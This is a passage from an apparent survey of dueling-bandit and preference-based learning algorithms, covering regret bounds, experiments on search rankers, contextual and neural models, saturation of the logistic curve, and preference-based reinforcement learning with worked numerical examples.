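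Doubler and MultiSBM treat the two options asymmetrically, and both have proven regret bounds if every option has a utility and the chance of winning rises linearly with the utility gap. Doubler divides the run into periods, each twice as long as the last. A learner chooses the second option freely, while the first is drawn at random from the options that the learner chose in the previous period. This keeps the learner's rewards stable within each period but adds a factor of log T to the regret, where T is the number of rounds. MultiSBM keeps a separate learner for each possible first option and uses each round's second option as the next round's first. It avoids the extra factor, and over a long run its regret is comparable to that of a single ordinary bandit learner. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes a variant, MultiSBM-Feedback, that roughly halved MultiSBM's regret in simulations.

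If both learners use algorithms built for rewards that change arbitrarily, Sparring inherits their regret bounds, which grow with √(KT), much faster than log T.

### Experiments with search rankers

Most of the evidence comes from simulations based on search data. Researchers estimate how often each ranker beats each of the others, then use those probabilities to pick the winner of each duel at random. Preferences never change during a run, and no live users are involved.

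Zoghi and colleagues used 64 rankers from a public search dataset, each of which orders documents by a single feature such as PageRank. They estimated the preference table from 4,000 simulated interleaved comparisons per pair, with clicks based on human relevance labels. They ran RUCB on random subsets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, 100 times each, for up to 4.5 million rounds. The strongest competitor was Condorcet SAVAGE, which duels random pairs and drops an option once another has clearly beaten it. Over the long run, RUCB accumulated a fifth to a tenth of SAVAGE's regret, and it reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time.

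In the same data, more than 97% of subsets of any size had a Condorcet winner, but the share with a total order, which Interleaved Filter assumes, fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Whether a Condorcet winner exists seems to depend on what users are looking for. Among the 136 Microsoft rankers discussed earlier, Condorcet winners became rare in large subsets when the simulated users wanted general information on a broad topic. Komiyama and colleagues drew subsets of 16 and 64 from the same rankers but simulated users looking for a specific page, and reported that the chance of a Condorcet winner was above 90%.

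Experiments compared RMED with RUCB, Sparring, Interleaved Filter and several other algorithms, averaging over 1,000 runs for the six ArXiv functions and 100 for the Microsoft rankers. They also used a table of preferences among 16 kinds of sushi, drawn from 5,000 people in Japan. RUCB was the best of the older algorithms on every table. RMED1 had less than half of RUCB's regret on all of them except the artificial circular one, where RMED2 did much better. With 16 Microsoft rankers, comparing each option with the opponent that rules it out with the least regret, instead of with the winner, would reduce regret by less than 1.2% on average, so RMED1 is probably sufficient for search.

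Ailon and colleagues tested Sparring with six options on 15 combinations of utilities and preference curves and on the ArXiv table, running each of these 16 settings 400 times for up to 32,000 rounds. Sparring had the lowest regret in every setting, but the comparison did not include RUCB or RMED, which both beat it in later tests by Komiyama and colleagues. Those later tests may have been unfair to Sparring because they set its exploration constant to 3, which makes the margins in Ailon and colleagues' formula more than twice as wide as RUCB's.

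Wu and Liu compared algorithms on two sets of five Microsoft rankers, one with a Condorcet winner and one without, and averaged the results over 500 runs. On the set with a Condorcet winner, Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than RMED1, even though RMED1's regret grows at the optimal rate in very long runs. Much of the difference between the algorithms arises earlier in a run.

In the second set, three rankers tied as Copeland winners. Double Thompson Sampling kept exploring all three and did worse than a version of RMED designed for Copeland winners. Wu and Liu's improved version, D-TS⁺, breaks ties in favour of the option with the lowest estimated regret, and did better than both. Its regret also varied much less between runs. After a million rounds, the standard deviation was 13% of the mean, compared with almost 200% for the RMED version. This matters to a company that will run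 the algorithm only once and can't rely on good and bad runs averaging out.

Each of these papers found that its own algorithm performed best, and the main comparison between Double Thompson Sampling and RMED used only five rankers at a time. The results still consistently show that Interleaved Filter is a poor choice on regret. RMED1 and Double Thompson Sampling look like good choices for a short list with a Condorcet winner, and D-TS⁺ looks safer if there may not be one.

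### Getting the same duels twice

Two runs of any of these algorithms on the same preferences can compare very different pairs, because a few early duels that go differently can change which options the learner favours for the rest of the run. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* that this makes conclusions hard to reproduce or audit, for example when the duels become training data for a language model. Low regret makes the problem worse, because the learner spends most of its rounds on near-equal options, whose duels are close to coin flips.

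An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs choose the same pair in every round. The two runs share the algorithm's internal random numbers, but the outcomes of their duels are independent.

Their algorithms score each remaining option by its average win rate against the others and drop options with low scores. Before comparing the scores, both runs round them to the same randomly placed grid. Slightly different estimates then usually round to the same value and lead both runs to the same decision.

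Deb and colleagues' first algorithm, RepBTM, allows relaxed transitivity, so it drops only the lowest-scoring option each time. In their three-option example, A beats B 55% of the time and C 80% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. B has the highest average win rate, so a rule that dropped every option clearly below the top score could discard A, even though A beats both of the others. Their second algorithm assumes strong transitivity, under which the best option always has the highest score, so it can safely drop several options at once.

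Requiring replicability makes the regret bounds much larger. The first algorithm's bound grows with K⁴/ρ² and the second's with K²/ρ², both multiplied by a term that depends on the edges. For six options and a 90% chance of identical runs (ρ = 0.1), K²/ρ² is 3,600 and K⁴/ρ² is about 130,000. The settings in the proof for RepBTM are even stricter. With six options and a million rounds, they require trillions of duels before the algorithm can drop any option, even if one option wins every duel, so the algorithm would spend the whole run exploring.

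In experiments on synthetic and language-model preferences, repeated runs of ordinary algorithms soon made different choices, while runs of the replicable algorithms made the same sequence of choices at close to the target rate and still settled on the best option. Achieving this within a million duels would require looser settings than the RepBTM proof uses, so its guarantee would no longer apply.

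### Thousands of options

All of these algorithms become impractical when the list is long. RMED starts by comparing every pair at least once, which takes 15 duels for six options, about 500,000 for a thousand and about 50 million for ten thousand. Double Thompson Sampling skips this phase, but in every round it draws a win rate for every pair, which means about 50 million draws for ten thousand options.

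Performance can also get worse well before that point. Komiyama and colleagues ran RMED1 without its allowance for the length of the list. After ten million rounds, its regret with 128 rankers was 100 times its regret with 16. A small positive allowance largely fixed this, but 128 was the longest list they tested.

Methods that drop options after testing them evenly also scale badly with the number of options, K. Wang and colleagues found that the regret from duels in their elimination method has an extra factor of K. In an ordinary bandit, every trial of an option contributes to the same average, but a duel gives information about only one of the K − 1 pairs that include the option.

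Even an optimal algorithm can't avoid the lower bound. If the best option has an edge of 0.05 over each of the others and the run lasts a million rounds, ruling out each one takes about 2,800 duels. That comes to 14,000 duels with six options and 2.8 million with a thousand, which is nearly three times the length of the run.

These algorithms treat every option as unrelated to the rest. If a search engine adds a ranker that differs only slightly from one it has tested ten thousand times, the algorithms start with no information about the new one. To use the earlier results, a learner has to assume that similar options tend to perform similarly. Ailon and colleagues designed Doubler to allow this. Its right-hand learner can be any bandit algorithm, including one that describes each option by a list of features and predicts its utility from them, so Doubler can handle infinitely many options.

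## Predicting preferences for options never compared

When a film service adds a new film, it has no duels for that film, but it knows the film's length and cast. If the service describes every film by features like these and learns how much viewers value each feature, each duel between two films also gives it information about other films. It then estimates one number per feature instead of keeping a record for every pair, so it can handle a list that has thousands of films or changes every day.

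### Utility as a weighted sum of features

Suppose d numbers describe each option. The simplest model makes an option's utility a weighted sum of its features, written θ·x, with the same unknown weights θ for every option. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot (x-y)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two options' features, so the algorithm learns nothing about how viewers feel about length from a duel between two films of the same length.

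Researchers call this the contextual version of the problem because the features can also describe the situation, such as who is watching. The available options can change from round to round, so each duel's regret is measured relative to the best option available in that round.

The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed results most probable. They solve

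$$\sum_s (o_s - p_s)\, z_s = \lambda\theta$$

where $z_s$ is the difference in features in duel s, $o_s$ is 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost, and $p_s$ is the model's predicted chance of a win. The term λθ is regularisation, which Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, include in their version. It pulls the weights towards zero and keeps them finite when one option has won all its duels.

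The learner also needs to know how uncertain its prediction is for a particular pair. It collects the feature differences from past duels in a matrix V and uses V to calculate an uncertainty width:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top, \qquad w(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top V^{-1} (x-y)}$$

The width is small if earlier duels compared options that differed in the same way as x and y, even if neither x nor y appeared in any of them.

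### Two features and twenty duels

Suppose the only features are humour and action, and the service has run 20 duels between a comedy, (1, 0), and an action film, (0, 1). Two new films arrive. A half-and-half film, (0.5, 0.5), has half the comedy's humour and half the action film's action. An action comedy, (1, 1), has all of both. With λ set to 1, V has 21 in both diagonal entries and −20 in the other two, which gives these widths:

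| New film, compared with the comedy | Difference in features | Width before any duels | Width after 20 duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half film (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Action comedy (1, 1) | (0, −1) | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The half-and-half film offers more action than the comedy but less humour, and the 20 duels tested that trade-off. The action comedy offers more action and is just as funny, but no duel has tested whether viewers want the extra action when the humour stays the same. Further duels between the comedy and the action film would never bring the width for the comedy and the action comedy below 0.71, but a single duel between the comedy and the action comedy would reduce it to 0.58.

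The predictions alone don't reveal this problem. If the comedy won 14 of the 20 duels, the fitted weights are 0.38 for humour and −0.38 for action. Both new films then have a utility of 0, and the model predicts that the comedy beats each of them 59% of the time. But the duels only determine the difference between the two weights. Regularisation centres them on zero, so the prediction for the action comedy is little more than a guess.

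A service with paid raters can plan its duels to avoid such gaps. If it had used 10 of the 20 duels to compare the comedy with the action film and the other 10 to compare the comedy with the action comedy, the widths would be 0.15 for the half-and-half film and 0.29 for the action comedy. *Optimal design for human preference elicitation* (2024) develops this idea for a fixed number of questions. Its method calculates which lists of options to ask people about so that their answers also help to rank the other lists.

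Ji and colleagues instead reduce the number of labels collected during the run. Their algorithm collects a preference only if the pair's width is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it would collect one for the action comedy and skip the half-and-half film.

### The most uncertain promising pair

A learner that treated every pair as a slot machine that pays out when the first option wins would end up showing the best option against the worst, because the first option wins that duel most often (Saha, 2021, *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*).

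Saha's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), starts with some random duels. In each later round, it fits the weights and lists the promising options. An option is promising if, against every other option, its predicted utility lead plus η times the width for that pair is above zero. MaxInP then duels the two promising options with the largest width between them.

In the film example with η at 1, MaxInP rules out the action film because its predicted deficit to the comedy, 0.76, exceeds the width, 0.22. It also rules out the half-and-half film. It keeps the action comedy because its deficit, 0.38, is less than its width, 0.72, and so tests it against the comedy. With η at 4, all four films are promising, and MaxInP is equally likely to test the action comedy against the comedy or the action film. The action film has the lowest estimated utility, but MaxInP doesn't use the estimates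 to choose among promising options.

### A perturbed favourite and its strongest challenger

*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proposes an algorithm, CoLSTIM, that uses the estimates in both choices. It is based on another description of the Bradley-Terry model, in which Gumbel-distributed random noise is added to each option's utility and the option with the higher total wins. The win rates then follow the logistic function exactly. CoLSTIM imitates this process with its own estimates.

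After some random duels, CoLSTIM fits the weights and draws a random number within a fixed range for each option. It multiplies each number by the uncertainty in that option's utility and adds the result to the option's estimated utility. The option with the highest total goes first in the duel. As the run goes on, CoLSTIM increasingly uses one shared random number for all options instead of separate ones.

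The opponent is the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first, calculated from its predicted lead plus a multiple of the pair's width. In the film example, if the noise is small, the comedy is chosen first, and with a multiplier of 1 the action comedy is its opponent. The proof still holds if the noise is limited to almost zero, so that the first option is the current favourite. Exploration then comes from the choice of the second option, as in many of the algorithms for short lists.

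Bengs and colleagues ran simulations with 50 options and 10 features, drawing new features every round and averaging over 100 runs. CoLSTIM had the lowest regret in every setting, while MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson Sampling performed about the same as random choice, as expected, because it ignores features and keeps a separate record for each pair of options, and the options changed every round. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to choose the pairs, while MaxInP took about 160 because it compares the widths of all pairs.

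The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MaxInP. Saha's paper didn't report the settings used in its experiments, so Bengs and colleagues chose their own, including a multiplier of √(d log T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, this is 9.6, which probably keeps many weak options on the promising list for a long time. But the multiplier in Saha's proof is far larger, about 180 for the same run with a 5% chance of failure and the largest weights the proof allows. True utility gaps in that setting are at most 2, and a pair's margin would fall to that level only after about 8,000 duels in the same direction.

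### Why regret grows with d√T

Saha proved that MaxInP's regret is at most proportional to d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the confidence margins are valid, the best option is on the promising list, and any other option on the list falls short of it by at most 2η times the width between them. MaxInP plays the pair with the largest width, so the regret of each duel is at most 2η times that pair's width. A duel can therefore have high regret only if its pair has a large width, in which case the result is also informative.

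Each duel also shrinks the widths of later pairs whose options differ in a similar way. Over T rounds, the widths of all the pairs played add up to at most about √(dT). Multiplying by η, which contributes a factor of √d because there are d weights to estimate, gives d√T.

This bound grows with the number of features but doesn't depend on the number of options. Average regret per round is about d/√T, so with ten times as many features, it takes a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same average. Ignoring constants, reaching an average of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds with 10 features and a million with 100.

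Saha also gives a more complicated algorithm that works in stages, with a bound of about √(dT log K) for K options per round. With 10 features and 50 options, this is 6.3√T instead of 10√T. No algorithm can do better than √(dT) in the worst case, and showing more than two options at a time doesn't improve this limit if the learner only finds out which one won. Saha found that MaxInP often works better in practice than the staged algorithm, and Bengs and colleagues left staged algorithms out of their experiments because they tend to perform poorly in simulations.

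Weak regret can stay bounded when the list of options is fixed, as it does with Winner Stays. But Bengs and colleagues proved that when the options change, it can grow as fast as √(dT), or d√T if every feature can range freely between −1 and 1.

These are worst cases, in which the leading options may be almost tied. Ji and colleagues assume that the best option is always ahead by at least some gap Δ. Their algorithm's regret is then at most about d²/Δ however long it runs, and it collects about d²/Δ² preferences. With 10 features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 preferences, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They count regret only for the first option in each duel.

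### Gaussian processes

A linear model scores options by a weighted sum of their features, so it can't describe a preference for a middle value of a feature. Suppose a café wants to find the best temperature for its coffee and uses temperature as the only feature. If customers prefer 70°C to 60°C, a linear model predicts that they prefer 90°C to 80°C by the same margin.

A Gaussian process instead assumes that similar options have similar utilities. It is a probability distribution over possible utility functions, in which a formula called a kernel sets how strongly the utilities of any two options are related. Using a Gaussian process to find the best option from comparisons is called preferential Bayesian optimisation.

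With a common kernel and a length scale of 5°C, the correlation between two utilities is 0.61 at a distance of 5°C and 0.01 at 15°C. Since duels only reveal gaps, the learner needs to know how the gap in one pair is related to the gap in another. For pairs (a, b) and (c, d), the kernel for gaps is

$$k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c)$$

In the café, the gap between 60°C and 70°C has a correlation of 0.97 with the gap between 61°C and 71°C, but only −0.08 with the gap between 80°C and 90°C. A duel between 60°C and 70°C therefore greatly reduces the uncertainty about nearby temperatures but leaves it almost unchanged for much hotter coffee.

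If the length scale is too long, the learner becomes confident about temperatures it hasn't tested, and if it is too short, the learner has to test every temperature separately.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews several algorithms of this kind. One keeps an option from the previous round and pairs it with the most promising challenger, while another treats the choice of the pair as a game between two players. The algorithms' regret bounds depend on the maximum information gain instead of the number of features. This gain measures the most that T comparisons could reveal about the utility function. A kernel that allows more irregular functions has a larger information gain and needs more exploration.

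### Neural dueling bandits

A neural network can learn which combinations of features matter, so the designer doesn't need to choose a kernel. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), by Verma and colleagues, trains a network to predict utility from comparisons. In each round, the algorithm picks the option with the highest predicted utility, then chooses a second option optimistically to explore. With 50 options, it checks 49 pairs per round instead of all 1,225.

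The algorithm also needs an uncertainty width for the network's predictions. In the underlying theory, an option's features are the amounts by which the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly. These features go into the same matrix V as before. An unseen option counts as familiar if its predicted utility depends on the weights in the same way as the predictions for options already compared.

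As Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe it, the regret bound applies to very wide networks, in which these features barely change during training. In a smaller network, training can change the features, so a confidence width based on the old ones may be misleading. The full matrix is also impractical for large models, since a million weights would require a trillion entries. Language-model systems often use disagreement between several networks instead.

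### When one option nearly always wins

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, study saturation, a problem that affects all of these models. When one option wins almost every duel against another, the logistic curve is almost flat, so further duels provide little information about how much better that option is.

The amount of information that a duel gives about the utility gap is equal to the slope of the curve at that gap:

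| Utility gap | Better option wins | Slope | Duels for a standard error of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Many regret bounds multiply d√T by one over the smallest slope, to allow for the possibility that every duel could be as uninformative as the worst one. This factor grows exponentially with the range of utilities. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, the largest gap is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. With 10 features, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is then about 220,000√T. Regret can't exceed 10 per round anyway, so the bound adds no information until about 500 million rounds.

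A learner should be able to avoid this penalty, because it doesn't need to know exactly how bad a bad option is. If both options in a duel are nearly the best, their gap is close to zero and the slope is close to its maximum of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues point out that this only works if the learner chooses two good options. If regret counts only the first option, the second may be so poor that the learner gains very little information from the duel. This is a reason to care about average regret during exploration, even if only one of the two options will eventually be deployed.

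Another way to avoid saturation is to compare only options that are close together. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, study continuous settings, such as the temperature in the café. In each round, their method picks a random direction and compares two settings, one a small distance from the current setting in that direction and the other the same distance in the opposite direction. It uses the winner to decide which way to move.

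This method needs no features or kernel, but it assumes that quality has a single peak, so that moving towards locally preferred settings leads to the best one overall. Its regret generally grows with $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for √T. If quality also varies smoothly and falls quickly enough away from its peak, the rate improves to about √T. The bounds hold even if preferences change over time.

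### Removing the exponential factor

Zhang and colleagues credit earlier work from 2025 with reducing the effect of saturation for linear utilities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe an algorithm from the same year that removes the factor for kernels. For more general models, Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, obtained a regret bound proportional to √T that still includes a power of one over the smallest slope. Two papers from 2026 move this factor out of the leading term for general classes of utility functions.

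SI-CDB, the algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, first fits a utility function and picks the option it rates highest as the favourite. It then considers every function that fits the past duels almost as well. To choose an opponent, it scores each option by its fitted utility plus twice the most that any of these functions could reduce the favourite's lead over that option.

Suppose the favourite has a fitted utility of 3, a good rival has 2 and a poor option has −4. Suppose also that the data are consistent with the favourite's lead being smaller by up to 1.5 over the rival and up to 4 over the poor option. Adding twice these amounts to the utilities gives the rival a score of 2 + 3 = 5 and the poor option −4 + 8 = 4, while the favourite stays at 3. SI-CDB therefore picks the rival. A rule based only on uncertainty would pick the poor option, although the favourite is expected to win that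 duel 99.9% of the time.

GINOP, an algorithm by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both options together. It adds the two options' fitted utilities to the uncertainty about the gap between them and picks the pair with the highest total. That uncertainty is zero when an option is paired with itself, so GINOP compares an option with itself only when no other pair has enough uncertainty to make up for its lower combined utility.

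In both bounds, the exponential factor no longer appears in the leading term but remains in a second term that grows very slowly with the number of rounds. With 10 features and utilities between −5 and 5, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this second term is about 22 million for GINOP and about a trillion for SI-CDB. GINOP's bound becomes lower than the older bound of 220,000√T after about 10,000 rounds, and SI-CDB's only after about 30 trillion. Neither bound usefully predicts regret in a run of ordinary length.

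Ben Yahmed and colleagues also compared GINOP with existing algorithms in simulations, using 30 options, 2,000 rounds and 20 trials for each setting. They tested linear, kernel and neural models. GINOP had the lowest regret overall, although the kernel algorithm from 2025 that removes the exponential factor performed similarly. The researchers attribute the older algorithms' higher regret to their use of this factor in setting confidence margins, which makes them explore too much. All the utility functions were artificial, so these results don't show how well the models describe people.

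### How hard a class of functions is to explore

For general utility functions, the regret over a long run depends on two properties of the class of functions the learner considers possible. One is how many meaningfully different functions the class contains. The other is its eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each result can still differ from the prediction of a model that fits all the earlier results.

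A small class of utility functions can be hard to explore. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 options is good and all the others are equally bad. There are only 1,000 possible utility functions, but learning that one option is bad gives almost no information about which option is good, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them. If utility is instead linear in 10 features, there are infinitely many possible functions, but about 10 well-chosen comparisons cover every direction in which options can differ. The learner has to repeat each comparison because of noise, but it doesn't need to test every option.

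Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a version of the eluder dimension that accounts for the slope of the logistic function. The leading term of their regret bound grows with the square root of the product of T, this dimension and the logarithm of the number of different functions. For linear utilities, the dimension and the logarithm are each roughly proportional to d, so the leading term is about d√T, which matches a known lower bound. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This conclusion applies to how regret grows in long runs, because the second term of the bound still contains the exponential factor.

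The algorithms may not be practical. In every round, SI-CDB has to search over all the options and all the utility functions that fit the data, and its guarantee assumes it finds the exact optimum. Ben Yahmed and colleagues likewise leave efficient computation for general classes to future work.

All of these results require preferences to come from utilities, which rules out circular preferences. Krishnamurthy and Saha (2022), in *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability*, instead learn a function that predicts the preference probabilities directly. They prove an optimal regret rate, provided the class of functions contains the true one.

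### When the features are wrong

The guarantees for learned utilities above make a similar assumption, realizability, that the true utility function is one of those the learner considers. If it isn't, the uncertainty width can be badly misleading, because it measures uncertainty about the weights and not about whether the model is right.

Suppose the film service uses only humour and action as features, but viewers dislike very long films. A three-hour comedy has the same features as a ninety-minute one, so the model predicts that each wins half the time, with a width of zero, even if the two films have never been compared. A learner that looks for uncertain pairs would never test this pair. If it did, the result wouldn't change the weights, because the two films' features don't differ.

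The linear model of coffee temperature also fails when customers prefer a temperature in the middle of the range, because a linear function always reaches its highest value at one end. If the café can serve coffee between 50°C and 90°C and customers like 65°C best, the model will always recommend 50°C or 90°C, however many duels it is trained on. Adding the square of the temperature as a second feature would allow it to recommend a temperature in between.

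Errors like these can add regret in every round, whereas the regret from learning grows more slowly. If a missing feature lowers utility by 0.2 per round, it adds 2,000 to regret over 10,000 rounds. With two features, d√T is 200 over the same period.

Adding features reduces this risk but requires more exploration. If every option has its own feature, the model can represent any set of utilities, but d then equals the number of options, and a duel gives no information about options outside it. A Gaussian process or a neural network relies on a less rigid assumption than a short list of features does, but still requires the assumption that some options are alike.

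Getting the noise wrong seems to matter less. Bengs and colleagues ran CoLSTIM with normally distributed noise on simulated choices that followed the logistic model, and the results were similar to those with the correct noise. When the true noise was five times as variable as CoLSTIM assumed, its regret was somewhat higher and varied more between runs, but it still did better than the other algorithms. The features were correct in all of these tests.

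## Exploring an environment and a person's preferences together

A robot can't choose its trajectory directly, the way a café can choose the temperature of its coffee or a film service can choose which film to show. It can only choose a policy and run it, and the resulting trajectory may include dropping the bottle. The robot therefore has to learn the dynamics of its environment, meaning how each action changes the situation, as well as what the person wants.

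As in the earlier handover example, a robot can know a person's preferences without knowing its environment, or the reverse. If it has learned from a hundred comparisons that people want the bottle placed in their hand, but has released a bottle only four times and the person caught it once, it needs to practice the handover rather than ask more questions.

### What one trajectory teaches

A trajectory of 50 steps contains 50 observations of the dynamics, each recording which state followed an action. Comparing two such trajectories gives the learner 100 of these observations but only one bit about preferences, and that bit doesn't reveal which steps the person liked. The learner has to work that out, a problem called credit assignment. For this reason, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, expect a learner to learn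 the dynamics much faster than the utilities.

A common solution is to give each state-action pair its own utility and add these up over the trajectory. A trajectory's features are then the number of times it visits each pair, and the linear model for films applies unchanged. The learner learns nothing about utility from comparing two trajectories with the same counts, although it still learns about the dynamics from both.

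Randomness in the environment also lets a learner gain information by comparing an option with itself. Comparing a fixed search ranking with itself gives no information. But if a robot runs one policy twice, the person may catch the bottle the first time and drop it the second, and their preference between the two runs then shows how much a catch matters. A learner can therefore keep learning from the best policy without adding regret, though only about the situations that this policy reaches.

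### Generating trajectories and choosing questions

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues classify algorithms by how they produce trajectories and how they choose which ones to ask about. Most algorithms explore both the environment and the person's preferences through random variation in the policy. One algorithm from 2012 instead directs its exploration by drawing two plausible policies and asking about them if their trajectories would differ enough. Wirth and colleagues warn that directed methods scale poorly to policies with many parameters.

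Other algorithms use separate methods to explore the environment and the person's preferences. One from 2011 explores the environment through a policy search with its own random variation. The search maximises a score that includes a bonus for visiting different states from earlier policies, so that the resulting policy is more useful to ask about. The bonus is the policy's difference from the most similar earlier policy. For two policies that visit ten states each, the difference is −1 if they share all ten, 0.8 if they share four, and 2 if they share none. This approach needs new trajectories for several policy updates before every question.

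In a few systems, the person guides the exploration. For example, when someone corrects a robot's trajectory, the robot gets a new trajectory and learns that it is better than the original.

The number of labels depends heavily on when the algorithm asks for them. Suppose a robot makes 20 policy updates and produces ten trajectories for each.

| When the robot asks | Trajectories | Labels |
|---|---|---|
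| About every pair within each group of ten | 200 | 900 |
| Once after every update | 200 | 20 |
| Once after all 20 updates | 200 | 1 |

Asking the person about every pair takes too much of their time. Asking only after full optimisation uses few labels, but it can waste a lot of practice because the robot's early estimate of utility is often wrong. The robot might spend all 200 trajectories perfecting a fast handover before the person says they prefer slow ones. Several algorithms therefore interleave questions with policy updates, which lets the designer choose the ratio of trajectories to labels.

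The right ratio depends on where the robot practises. In a simulator, 200 trajectories may take almost no time or effort. If a person has to stand there and take the bottle each time, asking which of the last two handovers they preferred adds little to the time and effort of the trials.

Interleaved methods also have to pick a trajectory from each group. One algorithm compares the trajectory with the highest expected utility against the best one so far. Another trains several reward models on different samples of the labels and selects the pair on which they disagree most for the person to judge. The 2012 algorithm discards every trajectory that the person doesn't judge, so it learns nothing from those trajectories.

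### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm that Novoseller and colleagues propose, uses Thompson sampling for both unknowns. It keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the utilities. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one set of dynamics and one set of utilities, and calculate the policy that would be best if both were correct.
2. Repeat this with new draws to get a second policy.
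3. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory they prefer.
4. Update the dynamics using every step of both trajectories, and update the utilities using the verdict.

Suppose the person has caught one of four released bottles. If the learner initially treated every chance of a catch as equally likely, about two-thirds of its draws for that chance now fall between 0.15 and 0.51. Some of the policies based on these draws therefore rely on releasing the bottle, and others avoid it. After 100 catches in 400 tries, the same share of draws falls between 0.23 and 0.27, so uncertainty about the release no longer makes the policies differ much.

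For the utilities, the algorithm uses linear regression on the difference in visit counts, $x_i$, with the verdict $y_i$ recorded as +½ or −½:

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \tilde r \sim \mathcal N(\hat r, \beta^2 M^{-1})$$

M is calculated in the same way as the matrix V in the film example, including the regularisation term λ, but from differences in visit counts instead of film features. The estimate is $\hat r$, each draw is $\tilde r$, and β controls how widely the draws spread.

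Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, and at each step the arm can move slowly, move quickly or pause. The person prefers a trajectory with eight slow steps and two quick ones to one with three slow steps and seven quick ones. With λ and β both set to 1, this preference gives slow steps an estimated utility of 0.05 and quick steps −0.05. The arm has never paused, so the estimate for pausing stays at 0, with its full initial uncertainty. Pausing gets the highest utility in about 47% of draws, so the next policies will often make the arm pause.

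The proof that the algorithm settles on the best policy uses the same effect. If the learner stopped visiting some state-action pair, the pair's utility would stay uncertain. The learner would eventually sample a utility high enough to make a policy that visits that pair look best.

### The guarantee and its limits

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected regret eventually grows in proportion to

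$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is the total number of steps. Regret includes the shortfall of both policies. The researchers believed this to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

For six states and two actions, the formula gives about 10√T. In the proof's preference model, utility gaps can't exceed one half, so each comparison adds at most 1 to regret. With 50-step trajectories, the formula exceeds the largest possible total regret until about 10,000 comparisons. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it describes how regret grows only once the learner's beliefs about the dynamics have nearly converged, and it gives no estimate of how long that takes.

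The proof assumes that the chance of winning rises linearly with the utility gap, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that utilities add up over the steps. Someone who judges a handover by its worst moment doesn't fit the last assumption, because one frightening jerk would outweigh any number of smooth steps.

Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each version. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, the learner quickly finds a small reward and has to give it up to reach a much larger one. The second task used random environments with ten states and five actions. The third was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The algorithm clearly beat an older preference-based method that explores by taking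 random actions, and it came close to a Thompson sampling learner that received numerical rewards at every step.

In RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy verdicts than with almost perfect ones. The researchers explain that accurate verdicts make it harder to leave the small reward. Early in a run, a learner may have only trajectories near the small reward to compare, and accurate verdicts on those make it more likely to stay there.

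### Optimistic exploration over policies

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extends MaxInP from films to policies. A policy's expected features are the average over the trajectories it might produce. The algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best, then runs the two whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons haven't tested. If the dynamics are known, regret grows roughly as d√T for d features and T comparisons, as it does for MaxInP.

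When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm adds a bonus for each state-action pair that a policy is expected to visit, with larger bonuses for pairs the algorithm has rarely tried. These bonuses keep unfamiliar policies on the list of promising policies and make the algorithm more likely to run them. With six states, two actions, 20 steps per trajectory and a 5% chance of failure, the bonus for an action in a given state doesn't start to shrink until the algorithm has tried it there about 225 times.

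In the theorem for unknown dynamics, part of the regret bound comes from learning preferences and the rest from learning the dynamics. For the same example with 12 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the dynamics contribute about 7,400√T. Preferences contribute 12√T times the saturation factor, which is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve. If the largest utility gap between trajectories is 2, the preference part is about 110√T. It exceeds the dynamics part only when the gap is above about 6.4. These figures are rough, since the paper's abstract gives a different bound, about 1,400√T in total for this example.

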